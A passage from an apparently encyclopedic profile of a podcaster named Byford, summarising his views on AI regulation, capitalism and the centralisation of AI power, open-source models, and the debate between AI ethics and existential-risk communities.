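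He has said less about what new laws should contain. In the 2023 review, he and Rudolph agreed that statements of principle are of little use without action. Rudolph called herself a big fan of regulation and explained the AI Act in detail, while Byford mostly asked questions. He complained that the British government talked about innovation but offered hardly any regulation, and suggested that it could follow the EU or fill the gaps in the EU's law.

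### Capitalism

In May 2026 Byford made his broadest argument, about business incentives, on Kenny Alegbe's business podcast *The AI Opportunity*, in an episode called "Capitalism Might Be the Real AI Problem". According to Alegbe, Byford thinks the problem is the economic system rather than the technology, and that capitalism rewards centralisation, which AI speeds up. In this view, the result could be a small group owning everything, as in the film *Elysium*, or a society like *Star Trek*'s, which has plenty for everyone and is organised around human flourishing instead of work.

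AI might speed up centralisation because training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can afford it, and the ones with the most customers have the most money to train the next. Byford made a related point in 2023, after Rudolph told him about complaints that Google was sending Republican campaign emails to spam. He said the real problem was monopoly, in that a few companies control how people communicate and nobody outside can inspect the controls or the data behind them.

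One possible remedy is open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Alegbe's outline calls it the only real check on centralised power. It would let a small company or a council use a good model without depending on its developer. Somebody would still have to pay for training, and others could misuse the model. Alegbe and Byford also discussed local communities and "techno sovereignty", a country's ability to control the technology it depends on.

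It isn't obvious that capitalism is to blame, however. A government that owned all the data centres could centralise AI even more, and would be harder to sue. Alegbe also says that he and Byford explained in the episode why a 10% unemployment shock would break most modern democracies, which is doubtful. Spain remained a democracy when its unemployment rose from about 8% in 2007 to about 26% in 2013, although there were mass protests and new parties. AI could be worse if the jobs never came back, but then the danger would be how long unemployment lasted, not that it reached 10%.

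Byford's alternative has sometimes been modest. In the 2023 review he dreamed of an internet without adverts, and imagined people paying a small amount for a much better search engine based on a language model. He said a billion Facebook users paying a dollar a month would bring in a billion dollars a month. Rudolph objected that this would give one company even more control. Subscriptions remove the incentive to sell people's attention, but they don't stop a company from being a monopoly.

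### Existential risk

Byford called 2023 the year of existential risk, the risk of AI causing human extinction or something comparably final. That year he and Rudolph discussed TESCREAL, a critics' acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Byford regarded each movement as a way of deciding where to put money and effort, and not as a problem on its own. But the combination bothered him. He found it almost religious and thought it should not drive policy when there was so much to do now.

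A year later he was more conciliatory. He said he cared about both AI ethics and existential risk, and that people in the two fields work on different things and should not be "warring" with each other. Rudolph suggested that they fight because money is limited and each side wants to control the public debate.

A funder with £1 million might care about both present harms and future risks, but still have to choose between a project on unfair hiring software and one on keeping very capable AI under control. The choice depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and whether the research would help to prevent it. Byford has interviewed people with firm opinions on this, but in his annual reviews he has not said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.
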